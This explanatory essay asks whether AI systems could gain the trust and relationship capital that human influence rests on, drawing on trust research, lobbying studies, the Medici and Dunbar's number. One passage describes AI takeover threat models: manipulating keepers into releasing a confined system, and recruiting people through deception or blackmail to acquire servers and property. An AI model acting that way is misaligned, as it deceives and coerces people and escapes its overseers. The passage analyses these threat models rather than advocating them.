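# Can AI systems build the trust and relationships that human influence rests on?

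## What are interpersonal trust and relationship capital, and why ask whether a machine can have them?

Interpersonal trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party because they expect that party not to exploit that vulnerability. Lenders, patients, voters and business partners all trust others in this way. Widely trusted people hear news early, get their calls answered, and have colleagues who act on their word without checking. Sociologists treat these advantages as a form of capital. Psychologists and economists have studied trust between humans for decades, but whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could gain such trust became a practical question only when these systems could converse fluently, remember the people they dealt with and act with little supervision.

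One reason to ask is that the cleverest people do not run human societies. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman illustrate this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average and economists about 1.0, while chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees had scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7, and mayors 0.6. The chief executives earned about 1.9 million kronor a year, three times what the doctors earned. Barak and Edelman argue that if skill at processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

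The figures cover men in one country, and every group scored well above average, so intelligence clearly helps. Test scores also don't show what leaders have in place of extra intelligence, which might be stamina, family money or luck. But part of the answer is plausibly that power over people depends on who knows and trusts whom, and cleverness alone does not build those relationships quickly. An AI system much cleverer than any human might face the same barrier.

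### Trust and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party (the trustor) expects the second (the trustee) to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to take the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the trustee.

On this definition, trust is a state of mind, distinct from the risky act that may follow it. People can cooperate without trust when the risk is low. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Trust also differs from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, his staff can predict his reaction, so they keep bad news to themselves.

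Mayer and colleagues apply their definition only where the trustor perceives the other party "to act and react with volition". This condition matters for machines because it depends on what the trustor perceives. A woman who believes that her chatbot chooses to be kind to her can trust it in this sense, whether or not it really chooses. A driver cannot trust his brakes in this sense, even though he relies on them, because he does not think they choose anything.

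The driver's attitude is reliance, which means counting on something to perform, as one counts on a bridge, without expecting goodwill from it. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished reliance from trust by how people react to failure. A commuter is disappointed when a bridge closes, but someone whose friend passes on a secret feels betrayed. This distinction is easily lost in talk about AI, since people say they "trust" a navigation app when they mean only that it usually gets the route right. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) summarises earlier research as finding that trust in AI mostly concerns ability and reliability, and has little to do with honesty or goodwill. Much of that trust is reliance by the definitions used here.

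### The grounds on which people trust

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier theories of why a person trusts one coworker and not another. Some of these theories listed as many as ten traits of a trustworthy person, and Mayer and colleagues reduced the traits to three.

Ability is skill within a particular domain. People may trust a brilliant analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the other party wants to do them good, apart from any profit in it. The standard example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. The principles must be acceptable because someone who pursues profit at any cost is consistent, but most people would not say he has integrity. Mayer and colleagues point out that Aristotle similarly attributed public speakers'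 credibility to intelligence, character and goodwill.

The three grounds vary independently, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. A mentor may have great ability and a spotless record but feel no attachment to her protégé, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake to her. Mayer and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that integrity matters most early on, when a newcomer can learn of it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two people deal with each other directly. They built the model for workplaces and warned that trust between romantic partners may rest on something different. That caution bears on companion apps, which offer an AI character for friendship or romance.

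Trust can also be divided into cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence and dependability, and affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond and a sense of being cared for. The distinction comes from McAllister (1995), *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*. Ability and integrity contribute mainly to cognitive trust, and benevolence to affective trust. People may have one without the other. For example, a patient can have complete confidence in a surgeon she finds cold, and a man can be devoted to a brother he would never lend money to. People might likewise have only one kind of trust in a machine, so a finding that "people trust AI" means little unless we know which kind the researchers measured.

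### Relationship capital

Trust is a relation between two parties. Relationship capital is the help, information, introductions and support that a party can call on because it has many such relations. The idea comes from the literature on social capital, where three sociologists emphasized different aspects of it.

In the 1980s, Pierre Bourdieu described social capital as the resources a person can draw on through a lasting network of acquaintance and recognition. It depends on the size of the network and on how much its members own or control, so knowing five ministers may be worth more than knowing five hundred clerks. Maintaining it takes visits, favours and time.

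James Coleman was more interested in what relationships let a whole group do. His best-known example is the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where a merchant would hand another a bag of stones to examine in private, with no insurance against the other swapping a good stone for a poor one. The merchants could take this risk because they were closely tied by family, neighbourhood and religion, and anyone who cheated would have lost those ties. Traders without them would have needed bonds, insurance and lawyers.

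Ronald Burt studied the gaps between tight groups like those Coleman described, and called these gaps structural holes. Someone who knows people in two groups that have no other contact can carry news and ideas between them, and has some control over what gets passed on and when. Burt called such people brokers and found that managers in this position tended to earn more and be promoted sooner.

An AI system might easily gain a broker's advantage, which comes from the number and spread of contacts. The diamond merchant's colleagues trust him because he would lose a great deal by cheating them, and it is much less obvious what an AI system would lose.

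### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. A widely used early example, the psychologist Julian Rotter's 1967 questionnaire, has people rate their agreement with statements such as "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises". Mayer and colleagues note that items like this measure a general readiness to trust, which people carry from one situation to the next, rather than trust in anyone in particular. Later questionnaires name the party to be trusted. Answers may still be a poor guide to behavior. According to Yan and colleagues, questionnaires remain the most common way to measure trust in AI, although people may say they distrust a system and keep using its output.

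The trust game, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, measures behavior directly. A sender has, say, 10 dollars and may pass any part of it to a receiver, usually a stranger. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes on. The receiver then decides how much to send back, and may keep it all. If the sender passes all 10 dollars, the receiver gets 30. If the receiver then returns 15, both end with 15, which is more than either would have had if the sender had kept the money. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender ends with 0.

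| What happens | Sender ends with | Receiver ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Sender keeps the 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sends 10, gets 0 back | 0 | 30 |
| Sends 10, gets 11.16 back (the average share) | 11.16 | 18.84 |
| Sends 10, gets 15 back | 15 | 15 |

A sender who passes on x and gets back y ends with 10 − x + y, and the receiver ends with 3x − y. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned, y divided by 3x, measures trustworthiness. The sender gains only if that share exceeds one third. A receiver who cares only about money returns zero, and a sender who expects this sends zero, so both end up with less than they could have had.

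Humans do slightly better than that. In a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin, which Yan and colleagues use as their human baseline, receivers returned on average 37.2 per cent of what they had received, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. In the round above, a sender who sent 10 would get back 11.16 at the average share and 7.74 at a share one standard deviation lower. Trusting a stranger therefore earns a small profit on average, but senders must take the risk without knowing how much their receiver will return.

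The game has weaknesses. Some people send money out of generosity or because they enjoy a gamble, and a single round between strangers lacks the history from which most trust grows. Details also vary between versions. In the one Yan and colleagues describe, both players start with 10 dollars, which changes the totals but not the sender's risk. The game's main strength is that the sender has something to lose, and this is still true when a language model plays the receiver, as it now has in studies by several research groups.

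### Does intelligence turn into influence?

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether a very capable system would need to earn trust slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "social manipulation" among the cognitive superpowers an AI system might develop, alongside hacking and strategic planning. A system with this power could win human supporters or persuade its keepers to release it from confinement. On this view, social influence is one more skill, and a system that far surpasses humans in general ability can surpass them in this too.

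Others who share the worry don't assume superhuman intellect, and instead imagine enormous numbers of AI systems of roughly human ability working together. These systems could recruit people through deception, blackmail or sincere offers of good treatment later on, and the recruits could then rent servers and buy property in their own names. The methods differ in how much trust they need. A promise of future reward won't persuade someone who does not trust the party making it, and deception works only on people who believe the deceiver. Blackmail and payment in advance need almost no trust. They can secure cooperation without it, as the powerful manager did with the employee. So even if machines could not earn trust at all, they would still have some ways to gain influence.

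Barak and Edelman, who wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, doubt the premise about social skill. They say that anyone who has tried to take a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows how little greater intelligence helps. But a dog will often give its owner a bone that it would never give a stranger, though the owner is no cleverer than the stranger. If anything, the example suggests that a relationship can achieve what intelligence cannot, and it leaves open whether an AI system could have that relationship. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to surpass humans in marketing, which consists largely of influencing people, and this fits poorly with their scepticism.

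Their other argument is about trust itself. If an AI system ran a company by a strategy that was too intricate for anyone to explain and would work only if followed to the end, the directors would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman think a shrewd board is unlikely to do so, given how much people argue over the merits of human chief executives. That is persuasive for a new system with no track record. But boards give wide discretion to human executives whose judgement they cannot check, based on past results, so the argument would be harder to make about a system with ten good years behind it.

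In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool comparable to electricity or the internet, not as a separate, superintelligent species. They distinguish AI's capability from its power, the ability to change its environment. They argue that AI's effects depend on its power, and they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, in a passage that the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) highlights. In a later guide to the essay, on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better engineering alone cannot remove them. Trust is a natural candidate for such a limit, since other people grant or withhold it.

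Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", according to a reader who quoted the prediction back to them on the same newsletter under its earlier name, AI Snake Oil. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, counts this among predictions that events have already falsified or soon will. Even if the prediction held, it would cover only the hardest kind of influence. A trusted adviser seldom has to persuade clients to act against their own interests, because they already believe the advice serves those interests.

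Much of the disagreement is about where trust comes from. If it comes from saying the right thing to the right person, a system that converses better than any human should gain it quickly, and Bostrom is right to list influence as a skill. But if it comes from years of dealings, a shared background and the risk of losing one's standing, greater intelligence helps much less, and an AI system would have to find a substitute for each of these.

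### Two routes to trust

A machine can gain people's trust with or without their knowing what it is. An AI is undisclosed if people take it for a human or have not been told what it is. It benefits from what people readily believe about other humans, including that they have intentions and can care about someone, but it could lose that benefit if people find out. A disclosed AI, which people know is a machine, avoids that risk but has to gain their trust despite what they believe about machines. Some philosophers doubt that a machine is the kind of thing one can trust at all.

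Interpersonal trust and relationship capital apply only to AI systems that act as parties in their own right. When a salesman signs letters that an AI system drafted, his customers are trusting him, and his reputation suffers if the letters mislead them.

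## How do people build trust with one another, and what influence does it bring?

Two strangers can build trust by dealing with each other repeatedly, hearing about each other from third parties, finding that they share a background, or spending time together. Most lasting relationships draw on several of these. Researchers have estimated the value of the resulting ties in settings as different as modern Washington and fifteenth-century Florence.

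### Repeated dealings

Game theory gives the simplest account of why it matters that people will meet again. Suppose two traders exchanging goods can each deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each gains 3. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheater gains 5 and the partner gains 0. If both cheat, each gains 1. In a single exchange, a trader gains more by cheating whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other is honest, 1 rather than 0 if the other cheats). Two traders who care only about their own gains will therefore both cheat and gain 1 each.

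Now suppose that they expect to go on trading, with no fixed end. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight each trader puts on the next exchange compared with the present one. Both follow the same rule, which is to be honest until the other cheats and to cheat in every exchange after that. A trader who stays honest can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and a trader who cheats gains 5 now but only 1 in each later exchange:

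5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Honesty does at least as well as cheating when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Cheating gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later exchange, and at a weight of 0.5 the weighted losses add up to 2, the same as the gain.

| Weight on the next exchange (δ) | Total from staying honest | Total from cheating now |
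|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 14.00 |

The weight a trader gives to future dealings with a partner depends on both the trader's patience and the chance of meeting again. A trader who values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, but has only an even chance of seeing this partner again, has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and will cheat.

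The result depends on several assumptions. Each trader must notice when the other cheats and recognise the cheat next time. A cheat who could return under a new name and be treated like any other stranger would collect 5 again and again. The traders must also not know in advance which exchange will be their last. If both know that the tenth is the last, neither has a reason to be honest in it, so honesty in the ninth brings no later benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. Finally, each trader must care about losing the relationship, or the threat of losing it will not deter cheating. Even when all these assumptions hold, repetition only makes cooperation possible, because two traders who each expect the other to cheat will go on cheating.

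A trader who is honest only for fear of losing business resembles the employee who behaves well because a powerful manager is watching. His partner can predict his conduct without believing that he has any integrity. But each time a trader passes up a chance to profit by cheating, his partner also learns something about his character, and how much depends on the size of the temptation. If cheating on one deal would bring 50 instead of 5, and later deals return to the old scale, honesty pays only when 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 47, which requires a weight on future deals, δ, of about 0.96. Years of honesty in small deals are therefore weak evidence that a trader will be honest in a very large one.

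### What third parties pass on

Many people deal with each other only once, but honesty can still benefit them if others hear about cheating. Suppose a trader meets a new partner every time, and each time he cheats, there is a probability q that all his later partners find out. They will then cheat him too, without harming their own reputations. Cheating still gains him 2 now, but the expected loss is q × 2δ/(1 − δ). With a weight δ of 0.9, honesty is the better choice if the chance of exposure is at least one in nine. With a weight of 0.6, the chance must be at least two in three. Gossip can therefore keep people honest with strangers if it is mostly accurate and identifies the right person.

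Third parties can also guarantee someone's conduct, which is more convincing than merely speaking well of them because the guarantor loses something if they are wrong. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) describe how friends of an exiled citizen in Renaissance Florence posted a bond to guarantee his good behaviour, risking their standing as well as their money. The friends of one exile, Donato Acciaiuoli, put up 20,000 florins, nearly as much as the median clan in either of the city's rival parties owned a generation later.

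### Shared background

People tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. This tendency was extreme in Florence, where Padgett and Ansell found that four of the most eminent families directed about 90 per cent of their marriage, business, political and friendship ties to other patrician families, those with a long history of holding office.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) studied American federal lobbyists between 1999 and 2008, and counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if she had given money to his campaign. Among a politician's connected lobbyists who did not specialise in any issue, only about 17 per cent belonged to the opposite party. Lobbyists also tended to follow the politicians they were connected to into new areas of policy, taking up defence, for example, when a politician moved from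 a health committee to a defence one. The paper found no such tendency when the two belonged to different parties.

These figures show who associates with whom, which is a rough guide to who trusts whom. People also choose their political party, so sharing one is closer to sharing opinions than to sharing an upbringing. Part of the effect of a common background probably comes from repeated contact and gossip, since people from the same circle expect to meet again and know many of the same people.

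Expertise can partly make up for not being on the same side. The share of connected lobbyists from the opposite party was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists than among non-specialists. Bertrand and colleagues explain this with a result from the theory of communication, in which a politician learns more from two informants biased in opposite directions because each makes it harder for the other to exaggerate. Still, specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6 per cent of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from his own party made up 59.1 per cent.

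### Hours together

The University of Kansas's *How to make friends?* (2018) describes two studies in which Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, tried to measure how long friendship takes to develop. In the first, 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months each thought of someone they had met since, reported the hours they had spent together, and rated the relationship on a four-stage scale from acquaintance to close friend. In the second, 112 first-year students at the university described two people they had met in their first two weeks there, and Hall asked about the same people four and seven weeks later.

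Hall combined the two to estimate that a casual friendship takes 40 to 60 hours together to form, a friendship 80 to 100, and a close friendship more than 200. Time spent on things like joking and playing video games contributed more to friendship than time spent working together. Florida Tech's *331 Time & Close Friendship*, a summary of the same research, adds that people who remained acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in nine weeks.

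Some people get through these hours quickly. Hall found students who spent a third of their waking hours in a month with one friend, or about 160 hours if they were awake for 16 hours a day. But time spent with one friend leaves less for others. Making ten close friends at 200 hours each would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, which is one reason people have so few.

Hall did not assign people to spend time together, so the hours may be partly a result of the friendship. People who like each other at once will both meet more often and feel closer. The figures also describe friendship, which mostly involves affective trust. A patient, by contrast, may have confidence in a surgeon's skill after twenty minutes and a recommendation from her doctor. Still, hours spent working together counted for little toward friendship, which suggests that being useful to someone is a slow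 way to become a friend.

### What a senator's former aide can sell

Many Washington lobbyists once worked for the politicians they now lobby. The popular view is that clients pay them for access, but in early surveys lobbyists rated knowledge of policy and procedure above personal contacts. Contacts and knowledge are hard to separate because aides acquire both in the same job.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2011), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the value of a lobbyist's connections from the value of her knowledge of Congress. When a senator leaves office, his former aide still knows how Congress works but no longer has a tie to a serving senator. They followed 1,113 former congressional staff who had become lobbyists through 22 half-year periods from 1998 to 2008. In that time, 88 of them saw a senator they had worked for leave office, and 145 saw a representative leave.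 They compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the departure. The control group was lobbyists whose former employers were in the same party and chamber but had stayed in office.

Losing a senator cut a former aide's revenue by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year for the median aide, counting the full value of contracts she shared with colleagues. Revenue had not been falling beforehand. It dropped in the first half-year after the senator left and was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. An earlier draft, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), reported the same sharp fall in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly.

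The size of the loss also depended on the senator's power. Lobbyists lost 36 per cent if he had sat on the Finance committee and 31 per cent if he had sat on Appropriations, both of which deal with the budget. If he had sat on neither, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues detected no loss.

The drop in revenue is strong evidence that connections have value apart from general skill, since a lobbyist does not become less able on the day her senator retires. It is weaker evidence about trust, because a former aide also knows how her senator thinks, what his voters want and which arguments move him. That knowledge loses its value when he leaves, whether or not he trusted her. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured what clients paid, and had no direct evidence that the clients got the laws they wanted. About three quarters of the revenue remained after the senator left, which could reflect skill or the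 lobbyist's many other contacts.

### Whom lobbyists know and what they know

Bertrand and colleagues compared the fees on some 190,000 lobbying reports from across the industry. Having at least one lobbyist on the team with a connection to a politician who worked on the issue raised the fee by 8 to 10 per cent, compared with 3 to 5 per cent for having at least one specialist in the issue. On the average report, worth $63,200, the connection added between $5,056 and $6,320, and they estimated its value over a year's reports at more than $116,000.

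They then followed lobbyists who moved between teams to estimate what each one added. Specialists as a group earned no premium, while lobbyists with at least five connections earned about 6 to 10 per cent more. When clients began to spend more on an issue, lobbyists without special knowledge of it began working on it, and the specialists' average revenue did not rise. The value of connections varied with the parties' political fortunes. Republican lobbyists brought in up to 30 per cent more than Democratic ones in the first year of George W. Bush's second term.

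This comparison separates connections from skill less cleanly than a senator's departure does. Able and likeable people probably make more contacts and also do better work, and a lobbyist who sticks to a few issues may not be an expert in them. Donations are also an indirect sign of a relationship. The median donation was only $500, and if that were enough to create a valuable connection, any lobbyist could buy one and the premium would disappear. The donations therefore probably mark relationships that took much longer to build.

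The price of a skill depends on its scarcity as well as its usefulness. Expertise may be indispensable to lobbying and still be cheap, because firms can hire experts from universities or industry. An AI system that supplied expert knowledge at low cost would add to what clients can already buy easily, but it would not make access to a senator easier to get.

### The Medici as brokers

The Medici, a banking family, took control of Florence in 1434 over the opposition of a party of established families known as the oligarchs. Padgett and Ansell coded nine kinds of ties, including marriage, trade, loans and friendship, among 92 leading families, mostly from a book by the historian Dale Kent. The two parties had similar wealth, with the median oligarch family owning 21,053 florins and the median Medici supporter 20,874.

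The oligarchs had married into one another's families so often that several of them could claim to lead. The Medici's followers, by contrast, had few ties to each other and reached the rest of the elite only through the Medici. Of the families in that position, 93 per cent joined the Medici party. In Burt's terms, the Medici were brokers with no competitors.

The Medici also kept their followers apart. They married into patrician families from other parts of the city and did business with newer families close to home. Only 14 per cent of their marriages were within their own quarter, against 59 per cent of their economic ties. The patricians and the newer families despised each other and seldom met, so they were unlikely to combine against the Medici. Other patricians would hardly deal with the newer families, so even a little attention from the Medici meant a lot to them. About 90 per cent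 of the newer families with economic ties to the Medici became active supporters, so a shared background was evidently not necessary for loyalty.

The difference showed when the two sides came close to fighting. Rinaldo Albizzi, who led the oligarchs, told his supporters to gather in a piazza and seize the city hall. Only some came, and they drifted off as they saw who was missing. The Medici's supporters turned out at once, even though Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family, was in exile in Venice.

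Cosimo does not seem to have planned this. Padgett and Ansell argue that earlier upheavals had cut many of the patrician families off from others in their neighbourhoods, and that he realised only late, during a war with Milan, what his network could do. He seldom held office or made speeches, and usually sent petitioners away with a vague promise to look into the matter.

We can't tell from one case how much was due to Cosimo's skill, because another family might have wasted the same position. The 93 per cent may be too high, because Kent identified the Medici's supporters mainly from letters to and from the family, and people with ties to the Medici were the most likely to write to them. The figure also doesn't measure trust, since many followers depended on the Medici for access to everyone else and may have stayed loyal because they had no alternative.

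### What a machine would have to match

Some kinds of influence need much less than others. A specialist may get a hearing from opponents on ability alone, while a close friend needs the hours. But an AI system that was to build trust and influence as these people did would need most of the following:

- an identity that people can recognise from one meeting to the next, and that it cannot shed to escape a bad record
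- a future with the same people, with no known last meeting
- something that it would lose by betraying them, and would mind losing
- third parties who know its conduct and will vouch for it at some risk to themselves
- a background in common with the people it deals with, or enough ability that they listen anyway
- time with each person, perhaps 200 hours for a close friendship, much of it spent on things other than work
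- ties to people whom others want to reach, as the senator's aide and the Medici had

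## How many relationships can one person keep up?

The best-known answer is about 150, known as Dunbar's number after the British evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar. It counts stable relationships, not people one merely knows by name. Dunbar informally describes it as the number of people you could join uninvited for a drink without embarrassment if you bumped into them in a bar. Researchers still dispute the number and how he arrived at it.

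### From monkeys to humans

Biologists have explained primates' unusually large brains either by the difficulty of finding food or by the difficulty of living with others. Dunbar compared the two explanations in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992) and found that group size rose with the relative volume of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, while the ecological variables showed no such link. He inferred that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can monitor at once, and so how large its group can grow.

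To apply this to humans, Dunbar took the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain, and fitted a line of the form

log₁₀(group size) = a + b × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

Dunbar then put in the human ratio, about 4.1, and got 148, which people round to 150. The 95 per cent interval ran from about 100 to 230. He acknowledged that he was extrapolating well beyond his data, since no other primate has a ratio that high.

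Dunbar next looked for human groups of that size. In *Dunbar's number*, he recalls that 150 seemed low and that he went to the library to check it against hunter-gatherers. Their communities turned out to average almost exactly 150. But hunter-gatherers also live in bands of 30 to 50 and in tribes of 500 to 2,500, so a prediction of 40 or 1,000 would also have matched one of their groups.

### Counting people's contacts

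Better evidence comes from counting individual people's contacts. In *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, Dunbar (2020) collected studies whose average network sizes ranged from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154.

| What researchers counted | People in the sample | Average network |
|---|---|---|
| Members of households on Christmas-card lists | 43 | 153.5 |
| Mobile phone contacts, Europe | 26,680 | 134.3 |
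| Mobile phone contacts, China | 15,209 | 141.4 |
| Facebook friends, UK | 3,375 | 169 |
| Email contacts | 35,600 | 250 |

The estimates roughly agree, which is impressive given how different the records are, although the Christmas-card sample is tiny and the email figure is well above the rest. People also vary widely around the averages. Extroverts have bigger networks than introverts, and networks tend to be largest in people's twenties and thirties.

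Dunbar sorts a person's relationships by closeness into nested layers of about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, each about three times as large as the one inside it. *Sparing User Time with a Socially-Aware Independent Metaverse Avatar* (2026), which proposes a digital stand-in for a busy person, uses these layers to model that person's social world. The innermost layer, the support clique, consists of close family and best friends. Next come the sympathy group, whose deaths would cause deep grief, the affinity group of friends, colleagues and extended family, and the active network of everyone contacted at least once a year.

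The layers are less clear in the data than in the theory. MacCarron, Kaski and Dunbar (2016), in *Calling Dunbar's Numbers*, grouped people's phone contacts by how often they called them. The innermost and outermost groups matched the predicted sizes well, but those in between varied a great deal. *Comparative analysis of layered structures in empirical investor networks* (2019) found layers of 3–5, 10–15, 30–50 and 100–200 people among phone users and investors, which is close to the theory, but the ranges are wide. In two large Facebook datasets that Dunbar lists, the outermost layer averaged only 41 people in one and 27 in the other.

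### The case against 150

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation from primates with more data and newer methods. They allowed for shared ancestry, because closely related species are not fully independent evidence. Bayesian methods gave average human group sizes between 69 and 109, with 95 per cent intervals that together ran from 4 to 520. Generalised least squares methods gave averages between 16 and 42, with intervals that together ran from 2 to 336. The model they thought best suited to Dunbar's hypothesis gave 69, with an interval from 4 to 292. They concluded that naming any single number is futile.

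They also point out that this kind of regression estimates an average, not a maximum. The top of the interval would be a better estimate of the upper limit, and in most of their models it is far above 150.

Their other objections concern the theory. Most primatologists explain group size by food, predators, infanticide and mating, and give brain size only a small role. de Ruiter, Weston and Lyon had already argued in *Dunbar's number* (2011) that humans develop cultural practices and social structures to make up for the limits of their brains. The statistical link between brain size and group size may also be fragile. In *Whatever you want* (2019), the same three researchers as in the 2021 paper varied which other traits they included in models of primate brain evolution. The p-value for male group size (the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none) moved from 0.039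 to 0.780, but the p-value for female group size stayed below the usual 0.05 threshold throughout.

The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard, Peter Killworth and colleagues estimated network size in the United States without using data on brains. One of their methods was to ask people how many members they knew in groups whose total size was on record. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population and a woman knows three of its members, she probably knows about 300 people. Across several field studies the mean was 290, almost twice Dunbar's figure, and the median was 231. The mean was higher than the median because a few people know very many others. Knowing someone takes less than keeping up a relationship, so a person could know 290 people and maintain 150 relationships. The harder problem for Dunbar is that the answer depends on which ties the researcher counts as relationships.

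### Dunbar's reply

In his 2021 reply, Dunbar says that his number covers meaningful relationships and that acquaintances belong to the layers outside it. Most of the reply is about statistics. Ordinary regression assumes that the predictor, here brain size, is measured exactly. Errors in those measurements make the fitted line too flat, so it predicts too small a group for humans, who are at the far end of the graph. From the same dataset, ordinary regression gave a group size of 71, while reduced major axis regression, which allows for errors in both variables, gave 158.

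Dunbar adds in *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On* that primates fall into four grades, each with its own line relating group size to neocortex size. Apes need a larger neocortex than monkeys to live in groups of the same size, so a single line fitted to all the species is flatter than the line for any one grade.

| Line fitted to | Method | Estimate for humans |
|---|---|---|
| All primates | Ordinary regression | 82 |
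| All primates | Reduced major axis | 132 |
| Apes and humans | Ordinary regression | 152 |

The 152 is less convincing than it looks, because the line seems to have been fitted partly to the human figure it is supposed to predict. Dunbar describes this grade as including humans and lists a separate equation for apes alone. With a ratio of 4.1, the apes-only equation gives about 140. That is still close, but the equation rests on four genera (gibbons, orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees), and most gibbons live in pairs.

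Dunbar also says his critics used the wrong kind of interval. For the ordinary regression on all primates, the interval is 56 to 122 if it covers only uncertainty about where the line runs, and 26 to 246 if it also covers the scatter of individual points around the line. Dunbar prefers the narrow one because he wants to predict the human average. But every point on his graph is already the average for a genus, and humans would be one more point, so the wide interval is the right one. Lindenfors and colleagues therefore have good reason to say that primate brain data cannot single out 150.

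Researchers separately dispute whether brain size predicts group size at all. Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, says that all but five of more than 50 published analyses found that it does. The critics had already objected, in The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*, that almost all the confirming studies used the same dataset. Dunbar's best evidence is now the direct counts of people's contacts, which don't depend on whether the primate data apply to humans.

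Recent work has done little to settle the number. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 906 people, who differed widely in how they thought they divided their energy among their closest 5, the next layer and the rest of their 150. The researchers explained Dunbar's theory to participants beforehand and supplied the layers, so the survey could not test whether the layers exist. It also ran in April 2020, when many people were seeing far fewer others than usual.

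### Memory or hours?

The number of relationships a person can keep up might be limited by memory or by time. Memory for faces is not the obstacle, since the experiments that Dunbar cites suggest that people can recognise about 5,000. He argues that predicting how others will behave and judging whether they can be relied on takes more mental effort than recalling facts about them. An address book helps with names and birthdays, but not with those predictions and judgements. Asked in Live Science's *Are humans limited to 150 friends?* whether modern technology had raised the limit, Dunbar said that it "hasn't changed anything".

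Time is one limit on how many relationships a person can keep up. Monkeys and apes bond by grooming each other, and some species spend a fifth of the day on it. An animal can groom only one partner at a time, which according to Dunbar limits primate groups to about 50. Humans can bond with several people at once by laughing, singing, eating and telling stories together. Even so, people give about 40 per cent of their social effort to the five people closest to them and another 20 per cent to the next ten.

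Suppose someone has three hours a day for other people. The proportions are the same for any other number of hours.

| Whom the time goes to | Number of people | Share of social time | Minutes a day for each | Hours a year for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest layer | 5 | 40% | 14.4 | 88 |
| Next layer | 10 | 20% | 3.6 | 22 |
| Everyone else in the 150 | 135 | 40% | 0.5 | 3 |

If this person gave everyone 14.4 minutes a day, three hours would cover 12 people and leave almost nothing for anybody else. Giving all 150 as much time as the closest five would take 36 hours a day. Time spent in groups goes further, since an hour at dinner with three friends counts towards three relationships, but that might double or triple the 12, still far short of 150. A better memory would not help. New friends also take time. Hall estimated that a close friendship takes 200 or more hours to form, which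 is more than two years of the time given to one of the closest five.

People's networks vary as we would expect if time limited how many relationships they could keep up. People with large extended families have fewer friends. Migrants in Spain, who typically had fewer people to choose from, tended to have many close ties and only a few casual ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Dunbar takes this to mean that people with time to spare prefer to spend it on their closest relationships.

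### The other person's time

A relationship takes time from both people in it. Dunbar told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that friendships beyond 150 become "one-way", as Deseret News (2025) reported. A singer with 11 million followers has one-way relationships with nearly all of them, because she has no time for them.

Even if an AI system could talk to any number of people at once, each person would still have limited time and room for only a few close relationships. Someone who talks to a companion app for 30 minutes a day gives it about twice as much time as the average member of their closest layer gets. If those minutes come evenly out of the three social hours, everyone else loses a sixth of their time, and a close friend's 14.4 minutes a day fall to 12. The app then competes for time with the user's spouse, sister and oldest friend, who have known the user for years and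 can visit them in the hospital.

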